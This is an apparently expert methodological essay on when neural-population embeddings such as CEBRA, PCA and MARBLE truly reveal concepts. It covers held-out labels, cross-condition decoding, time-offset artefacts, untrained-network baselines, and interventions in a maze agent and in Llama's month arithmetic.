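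The ranking of the variables is less certain because their scores are on different scales. Guessing gives 50% accuracy for trial type but only 12.5% for direction. A decoder that always picked the target next to the correct one would have 0% accuracy for direction but an R² of 41% for the targets' positions.

### What an ideal embedding should have discarded

Proposition 7 implies that an ideal embedding trained on hand position would not separately encode trial type. If a decoder can still recover trial type from the embedding, either trial type is correlated with hand position or training did not reach the ideal.

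Trial type is plausibly correlated with hand position, since a reach and a bump may move the hand along different paths or at different speeds. A researcher can check this by decoding trial type from hand position alone over the same time window. If this works as well as decoding from the embedding, the held-out variable adds no evidence. A stricter check is to compare active and passive moments with the same hand position. If these moments are still far apart in the embedding, the position labels cannot explain the separation.

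If a decoder can recover a held-out variable from the embedding, some of the difference in activity related to that variable remained after training. This is evidence about the neurons, but how much remains depends on the size of the encoder, the number of dimensions and the length of training. A researcher can save the encoder at several stages and decode the held-out variable from each version. If accuracy falls as the loss falls, training is gradually removing the variable, and a score from one stage is a poor measure of how prominent the variable was in the activity.

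Proposition 7 assumes that the activity determines the label exactly, but real neurons are noisy and leave some uncertainty. The best encoder then has to represent how likely each position is given the activity. If neurons specify hand position less precisely during passive movement, the embedding may separate passive moments from active ones even when the hand position is the same. It would then reveal trial type only because trial type affects how precisely the neurons specify position.

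These problems make a held-out variable hard to interpret, but leaving out the concept's own label is still a stronger test than supplying it. Suppose the observer of the maze agent trains an embedding with position along the shared corridor as the only label, then colours the points by the next turn. The positives for a corridor step come equally from left-turn and right-turn laps, so training pulls the two kinds of lap together. If they remain apart at matched positions, they do so despite the training. Training with "left" and "right" as labels would instead push them apart.

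A negative result is much weaker evidence. Left-turn and right-turn laps could form widely separated strands in the original activity, and an encoder trained well on position would still merge them because position doesn't distinguish them. The concept's absence is informative only in an embedding that wasn't trained to discard it, such as a time-contrastive one.

### Testing across conditions

Holding out part of a label's range tests whether the encoder's arrangement extends to values absent from its training data. For example, a researcher could train the encoder on the first 120 cm of the rat's track and then use it to compute points for the last 40 cm. If those points continue the curve in the right order, the order must come from the activity, since the encoder had no labels for that stretch.

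Failure on the last 40 cm of the track would be hard to interpret. Many hippocampal neurons fire only in one part of the track, so those active in the last 40 cm may have been nearly silent during training, leaving the encoder little chance to learn what their firing means. It could therefore fail even if position were perfectly recoverable from the neural activity. Holding out a stretch in the middle makes the test easier but less informative, because the activity enters and leaves that stretch through patterns seen in training, and a continuous encoder has to connect them somehow.

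Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, held out whole conditions instead. They recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas while two monkeys responded to four images. For each image, the monkey had to release a button or keep holding it, and correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning, so the monkeys switched between two contexts that no single image could identify. The design balanced reward and response within each context, so neither could indicate the context.

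The four images and two contexts make eight conditions. An ordinary held-out test trains a linear decoder for context on some trials from all eight conditions and tests it on the remaining trials. Bernardi and colleagues' cross-condition test trains the decoder on some conditions, such as the rewarded ones, and tests it on the others.

Two invented neurons show why the results can differ:

| Context | Reward | Neuron A (spikes/s) | Neuron B (spikes/s) |
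|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | yes | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | no | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | no | 5 | 0 |

A decoder trained on all four rows can add the two rates. The sum is 15 in context 1 and 5 in context 2, so the decoder makes no errors on new trials of the same kinds. A decoder trained only on rewarded trials learns to use neuron A. It performs at chance on unrewarded trials, because neuron A then fires at the same rate in both contexts. Together the two neurons fully identify the context, but neither neuron distinguishes the contexts on both rewarded and unrewarded trials.

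In real recordings from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, ordinary decoding identified the context about 90% of the time after an image appeared, while cross-condition decoding was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, another prefrontal area, ordinary decoding was about 90% accurate just before the image appeared, and cross-condition decoding about 80%. Ordinary decoding also worked for most of the 35 ways to divide the eight conditions into two groups of four, so its success did not distinguish context from many arbitrary groupings.

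Bernardi and colleagues also tried the method on an artificial network that they trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. Ordinary decoding could recover all 35 groupings of the digits from the network's last hidden layer, so it could not single out the two the network had been trained to report. The method could, because only those two generalised across conditions.

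The evidence from the monkeys' mistakes is weaker. Cross-condition accuracy for context was significantly lower on error trials in all three brain areas, while ordinary accuracy was not. But in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the two fell by nearly the same amount, 0.069 and 0.063. The ordinary measure was noisier, so this comparison does not show that the cross-condition measure is more closely tied to performance.

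Other experiments vary the condition differently. Samborska and colleagues trained mice on problems that had the same structure but different physical layouts. Prefrontal neurons generalised across the problems, while hippocampal neurons were more specific to each one. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded from people as they chased virtual prey. They found neurons that responded to mixtures of the person's own position, the positions of the prey and predator, and gaze direction.

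To use the cross-condition test with CEBRA, the researcher has to hold the condition out of the encoder's training as well as the decoder's. If the encoder has already learned to place "context 1" moments from rewarded and unrewarded trials close together, a decoder trained on rewarded trials will generalise to unrewarded ones because of that training. In the invented example, a label-guided encoder could add the firing rates of neurons A and B, creating a common signal for context that neither neuron has. Bernardi and colleagues avoided this problem by applying a linear decoder directly to the neural activity.

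### Two labels for the same laps

Neither held-out data nor a shuffle can separate two labels that always occur together. Because the maze agent strictly alternates its turns, a decoder could predict the next turn perfectly on every new lap from either a plan for that turn or a memory of the last one.

To get laps that break the pattern, a researcher can train an agent with an additional input that cues each turn, then cue the turns in random order. The researcher trains the decoder for the next turn on alternating laps only and tests it on all four combinations.

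| Last turn | Next turn | Share of laps, strict alternation | Share of laps, random cues | Prediction from a plan | Prediction from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Left | 1/2 | 1/4 | left | left |
| Left | Right | 1/2 | 1/4 | right | right |
| Left | Left | 0 | 1/4 | left | right |
| Right | Right | 0 | 1/4 | right | left |

Only the last two rows, where the agent repeats a turn, distinguish the explanations. On those laps, a decoder that uses a plan is always right, while one that uses memory is always wrong. These laps need a separate score because a small number of them barely changes the overall accuracy. If the agent repeats a turn on 10% of laps, a decoder that reads only the last turn still predicts the next turn correctly 90% of the time.

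The cue introduces a confound because the network's activity reflects the cue as well as any plan based on it. The researcher could switch the cue off early and test later in the lap. With the maze network's leak rate of 0.0181, the direct trace of an input shrinks to 16% after 100 steps, though the recurrent connections may preserve it for longer. The researcher could also use two different cues for each turn, train the encoder and decoder on laps with one pair of cues, and test them on laps with the other. A decoder that depends on the particular input should then fail. Even a clear result would apply only to the cued agent, which may work differently from the original alternating one.

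In animal experiments, researchers often can't control a confounding variable, but they can record it. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (2022), the preprint of the CEBRA paper, suggests adding recordings of potentially confounding signals, such as body posture and muscle activity, to test how variables depend on one another. This helps if the signals sometimes vary separately from the variable being studied. If muscle activity always differs between left and right turns in the same way, recording it shows that the confound exists but can't separate its effect from that of turn direction.

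### Assigning neurons to entangled variables

Even when two variables vary separately, the same neurons may respond to both. *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* (Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues, 2025) introduced xCEBRA to identify which neurons are connected to which variable. xCEBRA divides the embedding into parts, each trained with its own label, and can add a time-contrastive part for other variation. In theory, each label-guided part recovers only its own variable.

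The next step is to trace the embedding back to the neurons. An obvious approach is to measure how much each part of the embedding changes when a neuron's activity changes slightly, but this can be misleading. Suppose two neurons respond to the variables $z_1$ and $z_2$ as follows:

$$x_1 = z_1, \qquad x_2 = z_1 + z_2$$

Neuron 1 has no connection to $z_2$. But an encoder has to compute $z_2$ as $x_2 - x_1$, so its output for $z_2$ changes whenever neuron 1 does. The encoder uses neuron 1 only to subtract the part of neuron 2's activity that comes from $z_1$. In matrix form, the encoder's gradients and their inverse are

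$$J_f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_f^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the inverse correspond to neurons and the columns to variables. The zero in the top right correctly shows that neuron 1 does not respond to $z_2$. xCEBRA uses this inversion, called the inverted neuron gradient.

Recordings usually have many more neurons than labelled variables, so many encoders could recover the variables equally well while relying on different neurons. xCEBRA therefore adds a penalty for large gradients during training. In the linear case, the encoder with the smallest gradients is the one whose generalised inverse gives back the true connections. The theory concerns which connections exist rather than how strong they are. The team tested the method on simulated data with known connections, including simulated place cells, grid cells, head-direction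 cells and speed cells. They scored it by how reliably it ranked real connections above absent ones.

For a cued maze agent, xCEBRA could help show which units respond to the last turn and which to the next. It cannot do this for the strictly alternating agent, because the theory assumes that the variables vary independently. Under strict alternation, the two parts of the embedding would receive the same training, so xCEBRA would have no basis for assigning a unit to one turn rather than the other.

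## What embeddings trained without labels can confirm

If an arrangement appears in an embedding trained without labels, the labels cannot have produced it. A researcher who suspects that position labels shaped the ring in the rat's embedding can retrain on the same activity without the labels and check whether the ring remains.

Schneider and colleagues found that CEBRA-Time, which used only the order of the moments in time, produced an embedding that resembled the one trained with position labels. The resemblance is a visual judgement, but both embeddings also had the Betti numbers of a ring. They inferred that time-contrastive learning had captured the main structure of the activity without labels, and they recommend running both versions. Their decoders for position and direction also made significantly smaller errors with CEBRA-Time than with autoLFADS, t-SNE, UMAP or PCA.

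A ring that appears in an embedding trained without position labels is a good answer to the simplest charge of circularity, that the labels created the ring. But a label-free method still needs a rule for which moments belong together, and that rule can create structure too. Researchers can also use labels when they choose settings, assemble the data or compare embeddings.

### What the time-contrastive theorem requires

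Proposition 6 in the CEBRA supplement gives conditions under which time-contrastive training recovers the hidden variables behind the activity. Let $\mathbf{u}_t$ be their values at time $t$. For the rat, they might be position and running direction. The conditions are:

- Over the recording, the hidden variables cover a sphere or a convex region evenly.
- Different hidden values always produce different activity.
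- The hidden variables change over the chosen interval according to

$$p(\mathbf{u}_{t+\Delta t}\,|\,\mathbf{u}_t) = \frac{e^{\delta(\mathbf{u}_{t+\Delta t},\,\mathbf{u}_t)}}{Z(\mathbf{u}_t)}$$

- CEBRA's similarity measure, including its temperature, matches $\delta$.

Here $\delta$ is a scaled dot product on the sphere or a distance-based measure on the convex region, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If all the conditions hold, the ideal embedding is an affine transformation of the hidden variables.

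In time mode, unlike in behaviour mode, the recording determines the distribution of positive samples. Researchers don't know the hidden variables, so they can't easily check how those variables change. Agreement between repeated runs doesn't show how they change either, because runs can agree up to a linear transformation under much weaker conditions, as Schneider and colleagues prove.

The rat's movement violates at least one condition. Both forms of $\delta$ are symmetric, which rules out steady travel in one direction, but on a ring that represents position and direction, the rat only moves forward. With a short interval this may do little harm, because the same encoder processes the reference and the positive, so their order does not affect training. According to the supplement, training also tolerates minor violations in practice.

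Like the theorem for behaviour mode, this theorem doesn't account for the geometry of the activity. In the maze corridor, each positive comes from the same lap as its reference, so if the two strands of activity differ reliably, an ideal encoder will move them far apart, however small the difference. A wide gap in a time-contrastive embedding is therefore good evidence that the next turn can be recovered from the activity, but it doesn't show that the next turn organises the activity. To show that, the researcher has to measure distances in the activity itself.

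### How the time offset can merge two laps

The time offset, the interval between the reference and positive samples, can determine whether two kinds of lap look different. The maze agent repeats its path about every 700 steps. If those steps go once around a circle, left-turn and right-turn laps occupy opposite halves, but if they go around twice, the two kinds of lap coincide.

Both arrangements spread the points evenly, so the negatives contribute equally to the loss, and the arrangement with more similar positives has the lower loss. With an offset of $\Delta$ steps, the similarity of a positive pair is $\cos(2\pi\Delta/700)$ in the first arrangement and $\cos(4\pi\Delta/700)$ in the second.

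| Time offset | Similarity, laps apart | Similarity, laps merged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| 100 steps | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| 350 steps | −1 | 1 |

An offset of 350 steps is one lap, so each positive sample is at the same place as its reference but on a lap with the opposite turn. Training then merges left-turn and right-turn laps. Any offset between a third and two-thirds of the two-lap cycle favours merging them.

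Few researchers would choose an offset that long for laps, but a shorter offset can have the same effect on a faster rhythm. An offset of ten 25-millisecond bins is half a cycle of a 2 Hz rhythm, so it would favour merging opposite phases.

### Why repeated laps make rings

Even with a short offset, a ring is weak evidence about what the network represents. Any activity that repeats on every round trip and differs from place to place follows a closed curve. For example, if a rat runs at a steady speed, neurons that fire at fixed times after each drink of water, regardless of the rat's location, produce the same ring as neurons that respond to place. Trips at different speeds would be needed to tell the two apart.

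A ring doesn't require coordination between units either. If we shift each maze unit's activity by its own random number of steps, each unit's activity still repeats every 700 steps, so their joint activity still forms a closed loop.

A ring also does not mark where "left" ends and "right" begins. If the maze agent's embedding is a single loop, colouring it by the next turn splits it into two neat halves, but so does colouring it by the same labels shifted by half a lap. Chaix-Eichel and colleagues asked whether their agent alternates or follows one long closed path, and a single loop fits both descriptions.

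The encoder's window can also lower the loss when the data have no structure. If the windows are ten bins long and the positive sample is offset from the reference by one bin, their windows share nine bins, so the encoder can match them even if the neurons fire at random. An offset of ten or more bins removes the overlap.

The Allen Institute's *Using CEBRA-Time to Identify Latent Embeddings*, a tutorial based on recordings from mice watching films, uses a ten-bin encoder with offsets of 10 and 20, so the paired windows share no bins. They can still contain traces of the same event, because the recordings measure fluorescence, which fades gradually after a neuron fires.

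The tutorial's aim is an embedding that is consistent across ten showings of each film. If a researcher used that consistency to choose the offset or the number of dimensions, the film's timing would have helped select the embedding, even though CEBRA-Time never received that timing as a label.

### Loops in principal components

PCA involves no encoder and no choice of pairs, but it can still produce artefacts. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that wave-like components can arise simply because signals are smooth or shifted in time. In a commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording warn that plots of one high-variance component against another often have shapes that seem easy to interpret.

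*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through one way this happens. Every neuron in its example follows the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, but with a slightly different time shift $\tau_i$. Such shifts are hard to avoid when researchers pool neurons from different sessions. If $a_i$ is the strength of neuron $i$'s response and the shifts are small, its activity is

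$$y_i(t) = a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

The first component follows the signal, and the second follows its rate of change. Plotted against each other, they form a loop, because the signal rises from zero and falls back while its slope goes from positive to negative. If the standard deviation is 200 milliseconds for the bell curve and 100 milliseconds for the timing shifts, the second component has roughly an eighth of the variance of the first. That is large enough to look like a finding, although the neurons only rose and fell together with imperfect timing.

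The maze network's activity is smooth by design, so curves in its principal components need the same caution.

Researchers have long disagreed about a similar pattern in recordings of reaching movements, in which neural activity seems to rotate. In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, Lebedev and colleagues (2019) shuffled the experimental conditions separately for each neuron and still found rotations in the principal components. The rotations therefore didn't depend on how neurons varied together from one condition to another.

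*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* describes a dispute over whether rotations found in neural data reflect real dynamics. The researchers who first reported the rotations had checked them with shuffles, but a later team found that those shuffles couldn't identify trivial rotations. Others objected that the existing shuffles destroyed too much of the data's structure, and the more complex shuffle they developed supported real dynamics. As with shuffled labels, the result depended on what each shuffle preserved.

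### Clusters that do not exist

Label-free methods can also produce clusters that aren't in the data. In *Predictive variational autoencoder for learning robust representations of time-series data*, Wang, Tsin and Engel (2023) tested variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress each data point to a few numbers and learn to reconstruct it from them. They used artificial data with 31 measurements per point and three clusters that imitated wakefulness and two stages of sleep.

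In one typical VAE, validation error fell throughout 500 rounds of training while the embedded clusters spread into streaks. None of 288 VAEs with different settings separated the three clusters well, and lower validation error didn't mean better separation. UMAP plots of VAE embeddings with three or four dimensions showed more clusters than the data contained. The team notes that neither UMAP nor t-SNE is guaranteed to preserve short or long distances, and that both are sensitive to their settings.

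Held-out data are less useful for checking embeddings trained without labels than for exposing memorised labels, because a VAE can reconstruct new points accurately and still arrange them misleadingly.

Wang and colleagues got better results on artificial data by training the VAE to predict the next moment. They then chose the model whose embedded points moved least between consecutive moments, relative to the size of the embedding. This is sensible if the activity changes smoothly, but it would favour the wrong model if the network really jumps between states.

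### Comparing flows instead of points

*Interpretable statistical representations of neural population dynamics and geometry* (Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Nature Methods*, 2025) introduced MARBLE, which embeds neural activity without behavioural labels. MARBLE treats activity as movement over a manifold and divides that movement into local flow fields, which describe where the activity goes next from each small neighbourhood. A neural network then places similar flow fields close together. Because MARBLE compares how activity moves, it can compare networks with different units.

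Gosztolai and colleagues tested MARBLE on simulated systems, recurrent networks and recordings from primates and rodents. They report that, with little user input, it achieves state-of-the-art decoding accuracy within and across animals compared with current representation-learning methods, including CEBRA.

Better decoding shows that MARBLE keeps useful information without behavioural labels, but not that the embedding has the right shape, since decoding can work very well from an embedding that enlarges a small difference. MARBLE may also obscure differences that matter. The maze network's two strands could run through the corridor in parallel, with nearly the same local flow until the junction. Because MARBLE groups moments by flow, it might then put left-turn and right-turn laps together even if the strands were far apart.

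### Measuring whether two embeddings agree

Whether a label-free embedding confirms a label-guided one can depend on how their agreement is measured. For example, six moments in the maze corridor could come from the beginning, middle and end of one left-turn lap and one right-turn lap. A label-guided embedding puts the three "left" moments at −1 and the three "right" moments at +1.

The label-free embedding has two coordinates. The first is position in the corridor, with values −1, 0 and 1. The second separates the two laps. Its values are −0.1 and 0.1 in one version, so the strands almost touch, and −2 and 2 in the other.

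| Measure of agreement | Strands 0.2 apart | Strands 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| R², predicting the label-guided embedding from the label-free one | 100% | 100% |
| R², predicting the label-free embedding from the label-guided one | 1.5% | 86% |
| Moments with a nearest neighbour in common | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Correlation between the two sets of pairwise distances | −0.29 | 0.97 |

The first R² is perfect in both versions because linear regression can scale the second coordinate by any amount. It shows only that a linear decoder can read the next turn from the label-free embedding. The reverse R² measures how much of that embedding's variance the turn explains, which is almost none when the strands are close.

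The neighbour count treats all moments at the same point in the label-guided embedding as nearest neighbours. When the strands are close, each moment's nearest neighbour in the label-free embedding is at the same position on the other lap, so there is no overlap. The last measure is the correlation, across all pairs of moments, between their distances in the two embeddings. Distance correlation, a related statistic, ranges from 0 to 1 and, given enough data, is zero only if the embeddings are independent.

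Wang and colleagues used another measure, Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after the best shift, rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. It doesn't allow the tenfold stretch along one axis that makes the first R² perfect for the close strands.

These comparisons need no labels when both embeddings come from the same recording, because each moment in the recording has a point in both. Recordings from different rats share no moments, so the consistency scores across rats compared points averaged by position and direction, and therefore used the labels.

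If we average the six moments by next turn, we remove the variation that the label doesn't explain, and each embedding has only two points left. A linear map with a shift can carry any two distinct points exactly onto any other two, so every R² in the table becomes 100%, including the one that was 1.5%.

With artificial networks, researchers can avoid this problem by feeding the same sensor readings to each network and matching the embeddings step by step.

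### When a label-free embedding misses a real concept

A concept can be real and still have little effect on a label-free embedding. The turn accounts for only 1.5% of the close-strand embedding, yet the network might depend on it for every choice. PCA is especially likely to miss such a concept if the researcher keeps only the components with the most variance. Dyer and Kording also show that a dinosaur drawn with points can have the same principal components as a formless cloud. The best argument for using labels is that they can direct the encoder to a small signal that other variation would hide.

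*BrainWideBench*, from September 2026, gives an example of a signal that embeddings largely missed. Mice turned a wheel left or right to move an image, and decoders predicted the direction from activity in the second before movement began. Guessing gives 50% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for left and right. A linear decoder applied to the activity reached 61.4%, and the best pretrained model reached 68.9%. A small network trained on CEBRA embeddings reached only 52.1%.

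The activity therefore contained recoverable information about the mouse's choice, but CEBRA had lost most of it. CEBRA did better than the linear decoder on licking rate, however, scoring 0.327 against 0.151, where 1 is perfect.

The benchmark tuned CEBRA's mode on labelled data, so these results don't come purely from label-free embeddings. Supplying labels didn't reliably improve results either, since behaviour mode often did worse on tasks with one answer per trial, such as choice. Hybrid mode tended to do better on tasks that required predictions at every time point, such as whisker movement. The published table of settings lists only time and behaviour modes, so it is unclear how widely the team tested hybrid mode.

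The results with choice labels may have been poor partly because there were few independent examples. Each session had about 270 training trials, and the label was the same for all 50 time bins in a trial, so an encoder could memorise individual trials instead of learning what left choices have in common. The benchmark also averaged each trial's embedding over time before decoding, which could have hidden a brief signal.

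An embedding trained without labels may fail to show a concept, but this is poor evidence that the network lacks it. Before concluding that the concept is absent, a researcher should at least test whether a simple decoder can recover it directly from the network's activity.

### Labels that return through the data

In *Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease*, mice felt a touch on the left or right whiskers, waited four seconds and then licked on the same side. The team trained CEBRA models guided by stimulus and by choice. They also trained one they called fully unsupervised, to rule out an artefact of supervision. Left and right trials separated in it much as they did in the guided models.

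The unsupervised version did receive one label, the time elapsed since the delay began. With CEBRA's sampling for continuous labels, the positive sample for a moment two seconds into a left trial could come from a similar time in either a left or a right trial. Training therefore did nothing to encourage separating the two sides and somewhat encouraged merging them, which makes it more impressive that the embedding still separated them.

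How the team assembled the data is a bigger problem. They built "pseudo-mice" by sampling 200 cells from each of eight brain regions, pooled across sessions, and aligning the cells' activity by trial type and time. A single left trial could therefore combine cells from left trials in different sessions and different mice. This means the team had already used the side of the touch to choose which activity to treat as simultaneous before they trained CEBRA.

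Pooling cells across sessions can make a weak difference look dominant. Suppose each cell's activity differs between left and right trials by 0.1 standard deviations, and the rest of its variation is independent of the other cells. The best combination of 1,600 cells then separates the two sides by $0.1\times\sqrt{1600}$, or 4 standard deviations. Cells in the same brain often fluctuate together, which usually limits this gain, but pooling removes many of those shared fluctuations.

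The separation is still good evidence that the cells carry information about the side of the touch, but much weaker evidence that this information organises activity in any one mouse. The choice version has the same limitation, because the team sorted its data by choice. It also used 1,160 cells rather than 1,600, so a difference in loss between the stimulus and choice versions could come from how the team built the two tables.

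A time-contrastive embedding of a single session would avoid the problem. The team recorded all eight regions at once, and the control sessions averaged about 800 active cells, so their recordings could support that test.

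## Whether the network learned the concept and uses it

Suppose the maze agent's left-turn and right-turn laps form two widely separated strands, both in a time-contrastive embedding and in the activity itself. The next turn then organises the activity. But the strands might only reflect the sensor readings, as they would in an untrained network, or the network might not use them to steer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in which structure in the representations does not imply structure in the computation.

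On this view, no embedding, with or without labels, can establish whether a network learned a concept and uses it. A researcher has to compare the network with its inputs and with an untrained copy to find out what it learned, and change its activity to find out what it uses.

### How a random network records its input

Applying the maze network's update rule repeatedly gives

$$\mathbf{x}[n] = (1-\alpha)^n\,\mathbf{x}[0] + \alpha\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(1-\alpha)^k\,\tilde{\mathbf{x}}[n-k]$$

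where $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ is the tanh term of the rule. Each unit's activation is a weighted average of its past updates, and each update is a fixed, random function of the sensor readings and the other units. With $\alpha$ at 0.0181, the weight of a past update halves about every 38 steps, while a lap takes about 350. When the agent enters the corridor, the average still mostly reflects the loop it has just left. The two loops produce different sequences of readings, so the activity follows two strands.

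The record also changes smoothly. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, one step can change an activation by at most $2\alpha$, or 0.036, less than 2% of its range. The connections among the units can make the record last longer. The largest eigenvalue of $W$ has size 1.4, so some patterns of small activations can grow by up to 0.7% per step instead of fading, until tanh limits them.

None of this depends on training. The activity can also settle into a closed loop if the inputs repeat. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the loops in its trained agents this way. The agents solved the same maze or game level repeatedly, so their observations were nearly periodic, and a network in which small disturbances die out takes on the period of its input. In the paper's untrained networks, small disturbances grew, so a random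 network doesn't always keep a reliable record of its input.

### Comparing the network with its inputs and an untrained copy

If a network adds no noise of its own, its state $\mathbf{h}_t$ is a function of its inputs up to that moment, and a function can't add information. For any concept $z$,

$$I(z;\mathbf{h}_t) \le I(z;\mathbf{u}_1,\ldots,\mathbf{u}_t)$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The bound is the same before and after training. Training can only change the format, meaning how easily a given decoder reads the concept and how much the concept shapes the geometry. To say that a network learned "left" is therefore to say that training raised a particular score.

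This requires two baselines. For the first, the researcher fits the same embedding to the raw inputs, with the same labels, settings and held-out laps. For the second, they fit it to an untrained copy that receives the trained agent's recorded sensor readings. An untrained copy that steered for itself would soon hit a wall, and its readings would not be comparable. If $S$ is the held-out score, the part that requires training to explain it is

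$$\text{gain} = S_{\text{trained}} - \max(S_{\text{inputs}},\,S_{\text{untrained}})$$

In a hypothetical example, a decoder correctly predicts the next turn on 95% of new laps from the trained network, 88% from an untrained copy and 58% from the current sensor readings. A researcher who compared the trained network only with the sensor readings would attribute a gain of 37 percentage points to training, when training added only 7.

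The input baseline needs as much memory as the network has. Chaix-Eichel and colleagues trained two standard classifiers to predict the maze agent's next turn. Both reached an accuracy of 1 from the network's activity, but only 0.57 and 0.43 from the sensors. This shows that the sensor readings at one moment are not enough to predict the turn. It doesn't show that the network performed any sophisticated computation on them, because its activity also retains information from earlier readings. A fairer baseline would keep a running average of each sensor, with the same leak rate as the network. Eight such averages might be enough to tell which loop the agent has just left. CEBRA's ten-step window is far too short to give a baseline on the raw sensors enough memory.

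The comparison needs more than one untrained copy, because random networks differ, and each copy should have the same size and scale of weights as the trained network. If small disturbances grow in a copy but not in the trained network, they may obscure the concept in the copy and make the trained network look better than it should.

In the maze network, training changed only the output weights, and the output does not feed back into the network. Given the same readings, the network therefore has the same activity before and after training, apart from a little added noise. The gain over the untrained baseline is zero, so "left" was not learned in the internal activity, however far apart the strands are. Training adjusted the output weights so that the network could steer using a difference that was already there. The team did tune the leak rate and the size of the connections to the task,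 so a random network with other settings might have separated the strands less well.

### Position that becomes easier to read during training

Training can also change a network's internal geometry a great deal. In *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on data from a simulated agent wandering around a square arena. Five sensors measured the colour and distance of the walls in front of the agent. The network had to predict the next readings from the current ones and the agent's current move. It never received the agent's position.

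The team tracked position with canonical correlation analysis, which takes a weighted sum of each of two sets of variables, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then looks for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Here one set was the first three principal components of the network's activity and the other was the agent's two coordinates. Between epochs 50 and 150 of training, most of the information about position moved into those three components, while information about the sensor readings moved out of them. In one trained network, the three components held about 35% of the variance. Position had come to organise the activity as well as being recoverable from it, and the researchers used position labels only to measure this.

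They then compared 50 such networks with 50 that received the same inputs but learned to reproduce the current readings instead of predicting the next ones. Position did not move into the leading components of the second group. This is a better control than an untrained copy alone because it shows that the result depends on which task the network learned.

A simpler version of the task shows why prediction has this effect. The agent moves among 25 places on a grid, each with its own random set of cards, and a network predicts the next cards from the current cards and the move. Its hidden activity is $\tanh(\mathbf{w}_s+\mathbf{w}_a+\mathbf{b})$, with one vector for the place $s$ and one for the move $a$. Let $s'$ be the place just north of $s$. Going north from $s$ and staying put at $s'$ lead to the same cards, and in training the network came to produce the same hidden activity for both.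 Therefore

$$\mathbf{w}_{s'}-\mathbf{w}_s = \mathbf{w}_{\text{north}}-\mathbf{w}_{\text{stay}}$$

Every step north moves the activity by the same distance and in the same direction, wherever the step starts, so the places form a grid in the activity even though the cards have no such order.

The card task also shows why the input baseline matters for time-contrastive embeddings. Consecutive places in the task are neighbours on the grid, so fitting CEBRA-Time to the sequence of cards, with no network involved, would pull neighbouring places together and tend to recover the grid. Recanatesi and colleagues avoided this problem by using principal components, which ignore the order of the moments.

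### A network that can only alternate

In the Bordeaux maze network, classifiers can predict the next turn from the activity early, switching to "left" only a few dozen steps after the agent has turned right. In the first two principal components, the two loops form symmetric halves that a straight line can separate. Yet Chaix-Eichel and colleagues found that the network could do nothing with left and right except alternate between them.

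To produce other sequences, the team built a second network with two extra inputs, one for each direction, and switched on the appropriate one in the corridor. This network could follow arbitrary sequences, such as two left loops and then two right ones. The team concluded that the first network contained the rule only implicitly. An observer could read the next turn from its activity, but the network had no mechanism for switching to a different one.

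The sensors alone don't determine the next turn, so something in the network's state must. The trace of the next turn therefore can't be dismissed as unused, although the network lacks flexible control over that state. But the difference in state that steers the agent may not be the one the classifiers use. The output at each step depends on one weighted sum of the 1,400 units' latest updates, so 1,399 of the 1,400 independent directions have no immediate effect on steering. Some of them may affect it later through the recurrent connections.

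The second network shows that cues can control a network of this kind, but its leak rate was 0.065 instead of 0.018 and it received the cues at ten times the strength of the sensor inputs, so it doesn't show how the original network works. The team never altered the first network's internal state, so they tested neither a target direction nor a control.

### A circle that the calculation bypasses

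Feucht and colleagues found a clearer case of geometry that a calculation doesn't use. They asked Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier work had found that such models arrange the months in a circle, which suggests the model answers by moving six places around the circle.

Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the model's activity from one question into another. By layer 18, the activity at the end of the question already determined the answer, but probes found no reliable circle there until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the relevant activity from a question about months into a plain addition problem, the model did not name a month. In over 60% of cases it gave the expected sum, such as 14 for six months after August, or that sum plus 100. The model had added six and eight as ordinary numbers and would have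 converted 14 to February later.

The team used the correct answers to help find the target activity to copy, which risks circularity. One test largely avoids this problem. The team trained probes only on addition problems, then used them to change the sums in questions about months, weekdays and hours, and the answers changed as predicted. The team used the label-guided targets to help decide which of these probes to use for each kind of question, but the probes' directions came from addition alone. However, the team had to amplify the change tenfold, which may have taken the activity outside its usual range.

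### Damage and predicted change

Interventions on another maze agent show the difference between disrupting a behaviour and producing one. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a 128-unit recurrent network to find goals in random 10 × 10 mazes while seeing only the nine squares around it. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it returned to the start with its memory intact, so it could improve its route.

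The researchers turned each path into a 21 × 21 pixel image whose brightness faded with distance from the path. They compared the images with the activity by canonical correlation analysis, and each of the first ten modes had a correlation above 0.8. The target dimensions therefore came from recorded behaviour, with each image serving as a label of 441 numbers.

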